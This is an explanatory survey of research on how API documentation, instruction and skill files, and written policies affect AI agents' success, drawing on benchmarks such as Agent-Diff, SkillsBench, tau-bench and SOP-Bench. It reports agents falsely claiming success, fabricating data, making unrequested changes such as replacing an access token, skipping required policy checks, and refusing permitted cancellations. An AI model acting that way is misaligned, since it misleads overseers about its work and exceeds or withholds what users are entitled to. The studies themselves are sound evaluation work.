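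Documentation added 19.0 points to the weighted score on Hub tasks (95% interval 9.8 to 30.8) and 3.4 points on the other Box tasks (−0.9 to 7.8). The two strongest models, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Devstral, gained about 31 points on Hub tasks and nothing on the rest. Weaker models such as Llama 4 Scout gained on both kinds of task, presumably because their recall of even the familiar interface was poor. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception and gained almost nothing on Hub tasks.

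Hub tasks may also differ from the others in difficulty, so the 15.6-point gap may not be due only to novelty. But it is the best evidence in this area that a document helps most when it contains something the model doesn't already know. A model trained in late 2026 has probably already read about hubs, so the same page would help it less.

One Hub task was to create a new hub called "Model Evaluations" containing all the evaluation results from a certain folder. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted it without documentation. It found the folder and the eight files, but it didn't know how to create a hub, so it tried Box's collections feature instead. The reply contained only empty fields. The agent then listed the existing collections, found only "Favorites", noted that this wasn't the one it wanted, and stopped. Its final summary falsely stated that it had created the hub, added the eight files and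 verified the result.

With the documentation, the same model created the hub in its first request. A search for the files failed, so it listed the folder's contents, added all eight files, and read the hub back to check them. It made all eight required changes, compared with none before.

False claims of this kind generally seem to become rarer with documentation. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the errors in about 4,000 runs, and the share of runs containing fabricated results, actions or similar claims was 21 percentage points lower when agents had the relevant pages. But the labelling model could see each run's score, which may have biased it towards finding faults in failed runs.

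### The laptop order

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, a paper by researchers at the software company ServiceNow, describes a case in which documentation had the opposite effect. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to order a standard laptop from a ServiceNow catalogue with specified software options, such as Adobe Photoshop.

Without documentation, the agent found the laptop and its options but twice failed to send the order because of misplaced quotation marks. It then wrote the order to a file and sent it to an endpoint called `order_now`, which takes the item and its options together. The order was correct after seven tool calls.

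With documentation, the agent spent 12 of its 19 calls searching and reading. It found the official page on the catalogue's API, which describes adding an item to a cart and then checking out, but doesn't mention `order_now`. The agent followed those steps and received a valid order number. But adding the laptop to the cart didn't save the software options, which needed a separate request that the page doesn't clearly explain. The agent failed the task because it had ordered the laptop without the required software.

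Every step on that page works, so an editor checking for errors would have found none, but the page left out other ways to order. An official page that gives only one way suggests that this is the way to order, so the agent, like the children who stopped exploring a toy after a lesson, had no reason to look for another.

### Documentation across 729 tasks

The laptop order is one trace, and the same study also measured the average effect of documentation across three business platforms.

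| Platform | Tasks | Sonnet 4.6 without | Sonnet 4.6 with | Opus 4.6 without | Opus 4.6 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 330 | 73.6% | 67.3% | 79.1% | 81.2% |
| GitLab | 192 | 76.5% | 79.1% | 80.2% | 78.7% |
| ERPNext | 207 | 67.6% | 72.3% | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| Overall | 729 | 72.7% | 71.8% | 78.7% | 79.2% |

Overall, documentation made almost no difference to success. It raised Sonnet's average cost from $0.56 to $0.76 per task and left Opus's about the same. Even Sonnet's 6.3-point loss on ServiceNow is uncertain. A rough 95% interval, which treats the two sets of runs as independent, extends from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 1. Sonnet's 4.7-point gain on ERPNext is even less certain.

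That gain includes at least one task that the agent clearly completed because of a documentation page. In ERPNext, which is business-management software, the agent had to let a customer receive invoices without a prior sales order. The field that controls this, `so_required`, has a misleading name, because a value of 1 means that no sales order is needed. Without documentation, the agent saw a 0, took this to mean that sales orders weren't required, and left it alone. With documentation, it read a page that didn't name the field but said that customers can have an exception to the usual rule. It then looked up the field's full label and changed the value to 1.

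The researchers attribute the difference partly to how the pages are written. ERPNext's pages each explain one kind of record and how to manage it, while ServiceNow's API pages list everything the system can do without recommending a method for common jobs. But ServiceNow and GitLab are better known than ERPNext, so the models probably remembered more about them, and the study can't separate the two explanations. The models certainly remembered a lot, since another version of the agent, with no documentation and only a single tool for sending requests, completed 73.5% of tasks with Sonnet and 79.2% with Opus.

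These results fit the Box experiment better than they first appear to, because documentation added little for familiar interfaces there too. *Agent-Diff* also placed a few thousand tokens of relevant text directly in the prompt, whereas the ServiceNow agent had to search about 61,000 pages and was told always to consult them before making a request. Some of the cost therefore came from having to read first even when the model already knew what to do. An agent that consulted the documentation only after encountering an unfamiliar term or a failed request would avoid much of this searching, but it would still have missed the meaning of `so_required`, because nothing looked unfamiliar and no request failed.

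### What error messages reveal

A good error message can replace a page of documentation. In one *Agent-Diff* run, an agent asked Linear for "issueStates", which doesn't exist. The error message suggested "workflowStates", and the agent corrected itself in the next step.

Other error messages identify a mistake without giving the information needed to fix it. An agent set an issue's priority to "HIGH", and Linear returned an error saying the value must be a whole number. The agent guessed 3, but high priority is 2. Linear's documentation could have supplied the right number, which the error message didn't contain. The wrong guess is harder to notice than the original mistake because 3 is a valid priority, so Linear returns no error.

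The most troublesome failures produce no error message, as with the empty reply about collections in the Hub task. In another Box task, the service redirected a download to a new address, but the agent's command didn't follow the redirect and received an empty file. After 15 steps of failed workarounds, the agent renamed a folder using made-up data. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, but this feature depends on cookies stored in a web browser. When agents requested it through what seemed to be the right endpoint, the reply reported success although nothing had happened. Agents without a browser failed all ten tasks of this kind, whichever model they used.

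Outdated calls also often raise no errors, because maintainers usually keep them working for a while. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) tested models on problems that either a current or a deprecated call could solve. One customised model solved 31.7% of them if any working call counted, and 26.8% if only current calls did. Its outdated programs ran without errors and would keep running until an update removed the calls.

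### What a check of the final state can miss

Checking the system itself catches many of these silent failures, though how many depends on what the check compares. It revealed that the hub didn't exist, although the agent had announced success, and that the laptop lacked its software, although the agent had a valid order number.

The checks in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* test whether the agent produced the requested result, but not whether it changed anything else. One agent passed despite creating two identical problem records when the task asked for one. The researchers therefore examined the logs of agents' requests. They found unrequested changes, or attempts at them, in 9 of 465 tasks that only asked for information. One of these tasks was to read out a private access token for a news feed. Agents running on three of the four models tried to replace the token,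 which would normally cut off anything still using the old one.

The full comparison in *Agent-Diff* would catch the duplicate record and the replaced token, but it covers only the database's initial and final states. If an agent posts a confidential message in the wrong Slack channel and then deletes it, the database may look unchanged even though colleagues have read the message. An agent that opens files it should not read doesn't change anything either. Catching these actions requires a log of every request and a rule to check it against.

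The comparison also requires a list of the correct changes, written in advance. A company using an agent for real work can list everything the agent changed, but it usually has no list of correct changes to check against. To notice that the laptop order lacks Photoshop, someone would have to know what the employee asked for.

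## Instruction files and skill files for coding agents

Coding agents read the documentation of outside services and also texts that developers write especially for them. Most of these texts are instruction files or skill files.

An instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains general guidance about one repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. The agent's software loads this file at the start of every session. For an imaginary website that takes bookings for a swimming pool, it might contain these lines:

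```
Bookings are in src/bookings and prices are in src/prices.
Run the tests with: pytest tests/bookings
Store amounts of money as whole cents.
```

A skill file contains a procedure for one kind of task, which may come up in many repositories. This simplified example is for judging flood risk:

```
name: flood-risk
description: Find river stations at risk of flooding from flow records.

1. Take the highest flow of each year at each station.
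2. Fit a Log-Pearson Type III distribution to these values.
3. Compare recent flows with the level expected once in ten years.
```

At first the agent sees only the name and description of each skill. It opens the rest if the skill seems to fit the task. A skill file takes up little space in the agent's context until it is needed, but the agent may never open it. Some skills also come with scripts to run.

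### Do instruction files help?

More than 60,000 public repositories contain an instruction file, but the best evidence so far shows little effect on whether agents complete their tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from lesser-known ones. Each task was to fix a bug or add a feature, and automated tests checked the results. The agents tried each task without an instruction file and with one generated by a language model. The lesser-known projects also had files written by their own developers.

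| Instruction file | Projects | Average change in success | p-value | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Popular | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated | Lesser-known | −2 points | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers | Lesser-known | +2.4 points | 0.21 | +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038).

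The files affected what the agents did. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for installing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Following the files also led agents to run more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. Descriptions of a project's layout didn't help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps, presumably because a quick search works just as well.

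*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with newer models. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its attempts without a file and 55.6% with one, while OpenAI's Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. Because each agent had at most 17 tasks, the experiment had a 43% chance of missing even a 30-point effect, so these figures add little to the larger study.

Khatri's inspection of the near misses is more informative. In one task, the agent had to write code that renews a login token in advance. Its code renewed the token only after a request had failed, and it passed 109 tests but failed one. A file of facts about the repository wouldn't have supplied the better design the agent needed.

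One line in the instruction file for a project called opshin did seem to save time. It warns that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and its average working time fell from 45 minutes to 34. This result comes from only five tasks and could be due to chance.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, also found savings in time and output. They had Codex recreate 124 small changes that developers had made to ten repositories. With an instruction file, Codex's median running time fell by 29%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median amount of text it wrote fell by 17%. The researchers didn't test whether the code was correct, so Codex may have checked its work less in some of the faster runs.

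Khatri suggests that the two larger studies disagree because one tested Claude and the other tested Codex. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, and the developers' files raised its average cost with GPT-5.2 from $0.38 to $0.54 per task. However, the studies measured different things, and Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines. The files' contents probably matter too, since a line that requires extra tests makes a run longer and a warning about slow tests makes it shorter.

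### How common stale instructions are

All three studies used instruction files as they were, without checking whether each line was still true. A stale instruction is a line that was correct when written but became wrong because of a later change.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched the instruction files of 356 repositories for names of functions, files and other pieces of code that had since disappeared. Their program flagged at least one in 23.0% of the repositories, although only 1.27% of the names it checked were stale. The 23% is a rough estimate, because only 32 of the 50 flags that one researcher inspected were clearly genuine, but the program also misses names that developers added after creating the file.

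Skill files can go out of date even in busy, well-maintained projects. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, describe one at the software company Supabase. For 13 days after developers moved a dashboard to version 19 of a code library, the file still listed version 18 and instructed agents to avoid the newer version's methods.

### Three stale instructions in 732 runs

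*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studies three real stale instructions in detail. In each case, developers had moved files but left the old location in the instructions.

- In pyflow, a program for analysing Python code, the stale line was a command for running tests.
- In aghub, it was a step in a procedure for adding a component.
- In cog, it was the location of one piece of code.

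The researchers put small bugs into these projects and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix them. Each of the 22 tasks came in three versions, with the stale line left alone, corrected or removed. The table shows how many runs used the old location.

| Stale instruction | Left alone | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
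| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Whether agents used a stale line depended largely on the task. Every fix in pyflow ends with running the tests, so nearly every run used the stale line's command. None of the cog tasks needed the code the stale line was about.

In aghub, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report described only the general area of the problem. When the report named the faulty function and gave its correct location, Haiku still went to the old folder in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20.

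Agents fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs, with no detectable difference between versions of the instructions. A test that checked only the final code would therefore have found nothing wrong with the stale lines.

### The pyflow example, call by call

The pyflow instruction file gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. In July 2026, developers moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds`. They edited the instruction file twice afterwards without changing the command.

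In one task, the researchers reversed a condition in the code, which made one test fail. The table shows a typical run by Sonnet with each version of the file.

| Call | Stale command | Corrected command | No command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the faulty code | Same | Same |
| 2 | Reads it | Same | Same |
| 3 | Fixes it | Same | Same |
| 4 | Runs the command from the file, but no tests run | Runs the tests and confirms the fix | Tries to run the tests but can't confirm the fix |
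| 5 | Tries again but can't confirm the fix | – | Confirms the fix |
| 6 | Confirms the fix | – | – |

The fourth call with the stale command looked like a success, although the test program, pytest, had ended with an error because the folder no longer existed. The agent had sent pytest's output through another program, `tail`, to see only the last few lines. The shell, which runs the commands, reports the result of the last program in such a chain, and `tail` had worked normally.

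In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of these calls as errors. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its fix was one of these calls. The printed output usually showed that no tests had run, so the agent could notice the problem and try again. In 16 runs, however, Haiku discarded pytest's error output, which hid this message. These mistakes did little harm because the fixes were nearly always right, but if a fix had been wrong, an agent that trusted the reported success would have delivered broken code.

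Sonnet made 7.8 calls per run with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. This was the only clear difference in effort in the study, and the researchers treat it as exploratory. Removing the command didn't reduce the number of calls, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests and again needed 7.8. In aghub, some agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code even after the researchers had removed the line. Correcting a stale line therefore seems better than deleting it.

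Agents found the right location in 130 of the 133 runs with an outdated instruction, but mentioned that instruction in only 21 of their final messages. None suggested correcting it, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. This is understandable, since the task was only to fix a bug, but the next agent will run into the same problem.

### Why a missing folder corrects an agent and a bad convention doesn't

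An outdated instruction about coding style has a more lasting effect. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects whose existing code followed one convention while the instruction file required another. For example, the code might record its progress with Python's logging system while the file required `print` commands. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

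The new code followed the file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs. In 17 of those 20, the projects' original tests failed when the researchers restored them.

If the test folder is missing, the agent can't run the tests until it looks elsewhere, and a search turns up the right folder. But code that follows a bad convention, such as using `print`, still runs, so the agent can finish the feature without any sign that the instruction is out of date.

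The existing code is evidence against the instruction, but it isn't conclusive. The file would be right if the team had written down a new convention before updating its old code. A missing folder leaves no such doubt about which source is wrong.

Xu and Wu also point to how developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output, so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. The model receives the instruction file as an instruction and existing code as tool output.

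In a second set of runs, the researchers added a sentence to the user's own instruction file, asking the agent to prioritise existing code over documentation and report any conflicts. Agents then followed the existing code in 91.4% of choices, and all the tests passed. This fits the ranking explanation but doesn't prove it, because a clear instruction would probably change the agents' behaviour for other reasons too.

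The sentence was always right in this experiment because the file was the outdated source in every project. In a project moving to a new convention, the same sentence would make agents keep writing in the old style. Asking agents to report each conflict seems safer, since a developer can then decide which source to correct.

### What skill files add

Skill files have much stronger results than instruction files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, natural science and software engineering. Each task came with skills that people had selected for it and an automated test of the result. The skills had to contain general expertise, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer.

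*SkillsBench* tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and loads its files. Each combination attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, for 9,396 runs in total. These figures come from the latest version of the benchmark, which has changed several times. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against directly comparing results from different versions.

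On average, skills raised the success rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination of model and harness improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 points for GLM 5.1. The gain also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

The largest gains came from specialist knowledge. In one task, agents had to identify flood risks from river records. Without a skill, they usually tried simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution, and succeeded 1.9% of the time. They succeeded 68.5% of the time with a skill that named the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, which US government scientists use for this purpose, and showed how to calculate it.

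Shorter skills seemed to work better than exhaustive ones.

| Length of the skill text | Tasks | Gain in success |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | 22 | 19.0 points |
| Standard | 22 | 21.5 points |
| Detailed | 38 | 14.5 points |
| Comprehensive | 5 | 0.7 points |

This is only weak evidence that length itself does harm. The last row covers only five tasks, and each row contains different tasks, so the longest skills may have belonged to tasks where skills help less. A better test would give agents a short and a long version of the same skill.

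Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, though by no more than 7.4 points. Some of these skills recommended a method too elaborate for the task, or replaced a better approach the agent would have chosen by itself.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues also asked agents to write their own skills. An agent studied each task and wrote skills for it without solving it. Another session of the same agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

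| Agent | No skills | Skills it wrote | Skills people selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills didn't help, but their content may not have caused the lower scores. In most of the Codex and Gemini runs that the researchers inspected, the agent never opened the skills. In one Claude run, the agent used up the session writing the skill and didn't finish the task.

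Some self-written skills contained guesses presented as facts. In a task about a 3D scan, the skill listed the measurements as millimetres. The agent relied on this and got the object's mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The skill that people had selected contained a warning against this assumption. The example is debatable, because the researchers later changed the test to also accept answers based on millimetres.

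A skill that an agent writes from what it already knows adds no new information and may turn a guess into an instruction. Basing the skill on an outside source can add new information, and testing it can help catch wrong guesses.

### Turning public guides into skills

*MMG2Skill* (Che, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tried this with public web guides on 130 tasks in desktop software, Minecraft, Mahjong and Doudizhu. A model turns a guide into a skill that covers what to do, when to do it, what the agent should see if it is working, and how to recover if it isn't. The agent attempts the task, reviews a record of what happened without seeing its score, and revises the skill. It stops when it judges that it has probably succeeded, or after five attempts.

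The table shows average scores for six models.

| What the agent had | Desktop software | Minecraft | Mahjong and Doudizhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 42.7 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| The original guide | 42.8 | 42.2 | 45.1 |
| A skill made from the guide, first attempt | 51.1 | 43.9 | 47.9 |
| The skill with revisions, up to five attempts | 55.7 | 66.1 | 61.7 |

The original guides made little difference and may have done slight harm. People write such guides for other people, and the guides often include related tasks or assume a starting point different from the agent's. Turning a guide into a skill helped immediately with desktop software, where the written steps closely match the commands the agent needs. In the games, nearly all the improvement came after the first attempt.

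The complete system beat the agent without a guide by 12.8 to 25.3 points, depending on the model. Part of this gain may come from having more attempts rather than from the revisions, and the table doesn't show how much. In a fairer comparison on desktop software and Minecraft, two models did worse with the original guide than with revised skills, even with notes on their earlier mistakes and the same number of attempts.

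In one Minecraft task, the agent had to make sticks and already had some bamboo. Agents without a guide tried the usual recipe and ran out of time looking for wood. The skill made from the guide included the recipe for making sticks from bamboo.

### When a skill contradicts itself

A skill can contain mistakes even if nobody has changed the project around it. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 488 skills from GitHub and the skills for the 87 *SkillsBench* tasks. About two thirds contained at least one inconsistency. One charting skill, for example, gave version 6 of a code library in one place and version 7.9.0 in another.

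To test whether these faults matter in practice, the researchers built 49 tasks, each around one faulty skill from GitHub. Three models tried each task without the skill, with the original skill, and with a version in which the researchers had corrected only that fault. The score is the share of automated checks the result passed.

| Model | No skill | Faulty skill | Corrected skill |
|---|---|---|---|
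| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 |

Even a faulty skill was much better than none, presumably because the rest of it was useful. The models read the skills about equally often, but Haiku followed the faulty part and failed in 30% of runs, compared with 12% for DeepSeek.

Skills whose text described something their scripts didn't do caused 41 of the 97 failures of this kind. Agents did better when the text and the code plainly contradicted each other, passing the relevant checks in 13 of 18 such runs. This is probably because the agent can compare two conflicting claims, while a script that leaves out a described step may finish without an error.

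These figures don't show how often faulty skills cause trouble in ordinary work. The researchers designed the tasks so that the easiest solution would run into the fault, and many faults in real skills may never affect a result.

### Why curated skills gain more than instruction files

The 16.6-point gain in *SkillsBench* and the 2.4-point gain from developers' instruction files partly reflect how researchers chose the tasks. Li and colleagues accepted only tasks that were much easier with skills. They also chose skills that averaged 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't select tasks that the instruction files were likely to help with.

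Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models already know a great deal. The software engineering figure is a fairer comparison for instruction files, although it is still much higher than 2.4.

The remaining difference probably comes from what the texts contain. A good skill supplies a method that the agent wouldn't have thought of, such as the right distribution for floods, while much of an instruction file describes code that the agent can read for itself. Similarly, documentation for Box helped much more with the new hubs than with familiar files and folders.

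Neither kind of study shows how much skills help when nobody has matched them to the task. *SkillsBench* also lacks a control like Huang's guide to office supplies, so it can't show how much of the gain depends on the skills' meaning. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a more realistic test, in which agents must choose from a library of installed skills and may remember earlier work, but only its design has been published so far.

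## Company policies and standard operating procedures

A skill file helps an agent do a job well, while a company policy also limits how the agent may do it. An agent that changes flights or pays refunds must therefore satisfy the customer while following the policy.

### A simulated customer and a written policy

The customer-service software company Sierra introduced τ-bench (tau-bench) in 2024 to test agents that must follow a written policy while serving customers. One language model plays a customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent talks to this customer and uses tools to look up and change records in a database. At the end, software compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks, it also checks what the agent told the customer.

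*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) describes an airline task in which a customer wants to replace a trip from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami with a nonstop flight on the same day. He has a basic economy ticket for three passengers and will pay for an upgrade if the agent tells him what kind of ticket he has. The airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights but allows cabin changes on every reservation. The expected solution is to upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight.

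Later versions made the work harder. Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* describes τ²-bench, which added telephone support, where the agent guides a customer who must also act, for example by restarting a phone. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* added a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents, so the agent has to find the right policy before following it. In Sierra's *hyper-𝜏-bench*, a model has to build a customer-service agent from a company's records.

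According to Sierra's *Benchmarking AI agents*, the best agent in 2024 averaged less than 50% on the airline and retail tasks. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 led the airline table in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* with 80.0%. OpenRouter uses the test to compare the companies that host models, so its table does not reliably show which model is best.

The banking tasks remain difficult. When Sierra released them in March 2026, GPT-5.2 completed about 25%. It completed only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed, so poor searching can't explain most of its failures. By May, the top score was 37.4%, according to Barres, one of the benchmark's researchers. The testing company Artificial Analysis now ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7%.

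### Industrial procedures in SOP-Bench

A standard operating procedure (SOP) prescribes the steps of a routine task and the conditions for each. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,811 tasks based on ten such procedures, from classifying dangerous goods to inspecting aircraft. A language model wrote the procedures and human experts corrected them. The researchers then added irrelevant background, ambiguous wording and unnecessary tools to some procedures, because real ones have these faults.

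In the patient-intake tasks, the agent registers a new patient at a clinic. It must validate the patient's insurance and prescription cover, then assess risk factors such as smoking. It uses six tools that return prepared responses. Software compares the agent's final answer with the correct one.

Two standard types of agent averaged 27% and 48% on SOP-Bench in 2025. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested four openly available models on a larger version of the benchmark in July and August 2026. The best model, Kimi K2.5, gave the right answer and used at least half the expected tools in 85.5% of its runs on 12 procedures. The 2025 and 2026 scores aren't directly comparable because Schabert and Peters had rewritten the procedures to make them clearer.

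### Three ways to mishandle a refund

Suppose a customer booked a basic economy ticket three days ago, has travel insurance, and wants to cancel because she is ill. The airline policy in τ-bench allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds:

- the customer booked within the last 24 hours
- the airline cancelled the flight
- the ticket is for business class
- the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason

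In this invented case, the agent should open the reservation, confirm that it includes insurance, list the cancellation details, wait for the customer to say yes, and then cancel. The agent could go wrong in three ways.

| Error | What the agent does | Final record |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a required check | Takes the customer's word that she has insurance and cancels | Correct |
| Applies a rule outside its conditions | Cancels properly, but adds a $50 certificate meant for delayed flights | Wrong |
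| Refuses something allowed | Refuses to cancel because basic economy flights can't be modified | Wrong |

The first agent passes only because the customer told the truth. If it behaved the same way with the next customer, who falsely claims to have insurance, it would pay a refund that the policy forbids.

### What the final record leaves out

A database shows that a reservation was cancelled, but it usually doesn't show whether the agent checked the insurance or asked for confirmation. It also doesn't show what the agent told the customer. Tasks where the agent should refuse are even easier to pass by accident, because an agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged.

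Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, checked successful runs on τ-bench for such violations. They counted a success as clean only if the agent obeyed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

| Model | Airline: all successes | Airline: clean successes | Retail: all successes | Retail: clean successes |
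|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 68% | 16% |

Between 27% and 78% of the runs counted as successes contained at least one policy violation. GPT-5 judged the runs and could have favoured its own, but the researchers read all 131 suspicious airline successes and agreed with about 94% of its verdicts. In GPT-5's airline runs, about 35% of the violations were actions against the policy and 30% were false statements about it.

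Agents also take shortcuts in SOP-Bench. In a procedure for verifying businesses, Schabert and Peters found that between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs in which the agent skipped most of the expected tools. Someone who saw only the answers would think the agents had verified those businesses.

### Turning a manual into tests

One remedy is to test the whole sequence of steps the agent takes. Writing such tests by hand is slow, and a language model acting as judge can be inconsistent. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a method that turns a manual and a list of tools into automatic tests. One of its manuals covers office purchases. The agent should have a warehouse worker fetch an item if it is in stock, and order it if not.

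1. A language model reads part of the manual and invents a concrete request, such as one for a monitor that is in stock.
2. It writes checks on the agent's tool calls. For example, the agent must call `check_inventory` before `assign_warehouse_picker`, and must not call `create_purchase_order`.
3. Separately, it writes a world model from the same pages, stating when each tool may be used and what it changes.
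4. Software translates both versions into logic, and a solver searches for sequences of up to 16 calls on which they disagree.
5. The language model judges which version is at fault and proposes a correction. Software applies it and runs the solver again, for up to five rounds.

If C stands for all the checks together and W for the world model, the solver's two searches are, in simplified form,

C and not W

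W and every check except cⱼ, and not cⱼ

Suppose the language model left out the inventory check. The first search might then find a sequence that sends a worker to the warehouse without looking up the stock. This sequence passes the remaining checks but violates the world model, which reveals the missing check. The second search finds sequences that the world model and all but one of the checks accept, which suggests that the one check rejecting them may be too strict.

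Once a test is ready, software grades the agent by applying the checks to its list of tool calls, without using the solver or a language model. An agent that orders the monitor fails, and so does one that sends a worker without checking the stock, even though the right monitor arrives.

The code world models that played board games from their rulebooks could be tested only against recorded games. MANTRA compares two translations of the text, which can expose an error in either one, but the solver can't detect a misreading that both translations share. Anand and colleagues read every test that passed the automatic process and found no shared misreadings, but they removed a few tests with other faults. They kept 285 of the 703 tests they had generated.

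The 285 tests cover six domains. Three come from τ²-bench and involve airline, retail and telecom support. The other three are office procurement, airline cabin safety, and a doctor's job in the video game *Sneaky Sasquatch*. The longest manual, on cabin safety, has 16,644 words and comes with 148 tools.

Six models, most of them small, attempted each test five times, and none followed the manuals very reliably. On the retail tests, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 30% of its attempts and GPT-5.4 mini passed 35%. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 76% involved a call that the agent never made (usually a lookup), 20% a forbidden call, and 2% calls in the wrong order.

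In one retail test, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order that could no longer be changed. Qwen3.6 looked up the customer, the order and both items, and correctly left the order alone in all five attempts. Two smaller models opened the order and immediately tried to change it, also in all five attempts. Agents also failed to act when they should have. In the three customer-service domains, the most common forbidden call was transferring the customer to a human when the agent should have handled the request.

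### When the policy allows two answers

An agent can also fail a test because the policy has more than one reasonable reading. In another airline task, a customer complains about a delayed flight on a booking for three passengers. The policy allows a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation", but this customer doesn't want to change or cancel anything. The answer key still included a $150 certificate. In one run, GPT-5 changed the flights to satisfy the clause and then issued a $150 certificate, but it failed because it had changed the flights.

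Cao looked for such gaps in the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench. Before looking at any runs, he checked whether each clause covered the situation and its edge cases, whether it was consistent with the other clauses, and whether it relied on unstated assumptions. For tasks with failed runs, he then checked whether the agent had relied on an ambiguous clause and whether a competent person could have defended the same decision.

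He found 17 gaps in the two policies. They affected seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 retail tasks, where the tools blocked the disputed actions. Without the seven tasks, GPT-5's airline score rises from 60.0% to 64.5%, while the scores of Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 rise by less than a point.

The three models failed 305 airline runs in total, and 53 of those (17%) were on the seven ambiguous tasks. The gaps Cao identified explain less than that, because some of the 53 runs failed for other reasons, such as repeated tool errors. Faulty answer keys are a separate problem. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page from a university project that tests agents, describes airline tasks whose keys require a cancellation that the policy forbids.

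Whether a decision is defensible is partly subjective, but Sierra's own corrections support Cao's choices. By the time it released τ³-bench, Sierra had revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven on Cao's list. Under the new answer key, the customer with the delayed flight gets no certificate.

Sierra changed the tasks but left the policy unchanged. In Ivan Rossi's task, the customer now asks for the upgrade followed by the flight change, and the agent should comply. In a similar task, the customer now refuses any upgrade. The policy still leaves unclear whether an agent may suggest the upgrade to other such customers. Cao proposes adding a sentence that allows the agent to suggest it only if the customer asks. He didn't rerun the agents with the clearer policy, so its effect is unknown.

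Some evidence from SOP-Bench suggests that clarifying procedures can help a great deal. Schabert and Peters rewrote the benchmark's procedures to name the exact tool for each step, give precise thresholds and cover edge cases, and DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 61% to 83%. Neither inserting words such as "MUST" nor adding a list of tools to the original text was enough. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers found some of the procedures' faults in trial runs on the same tasks they later used for scoring. About four percentage points of the gain also came from correct answers that skipped most of the procedure.

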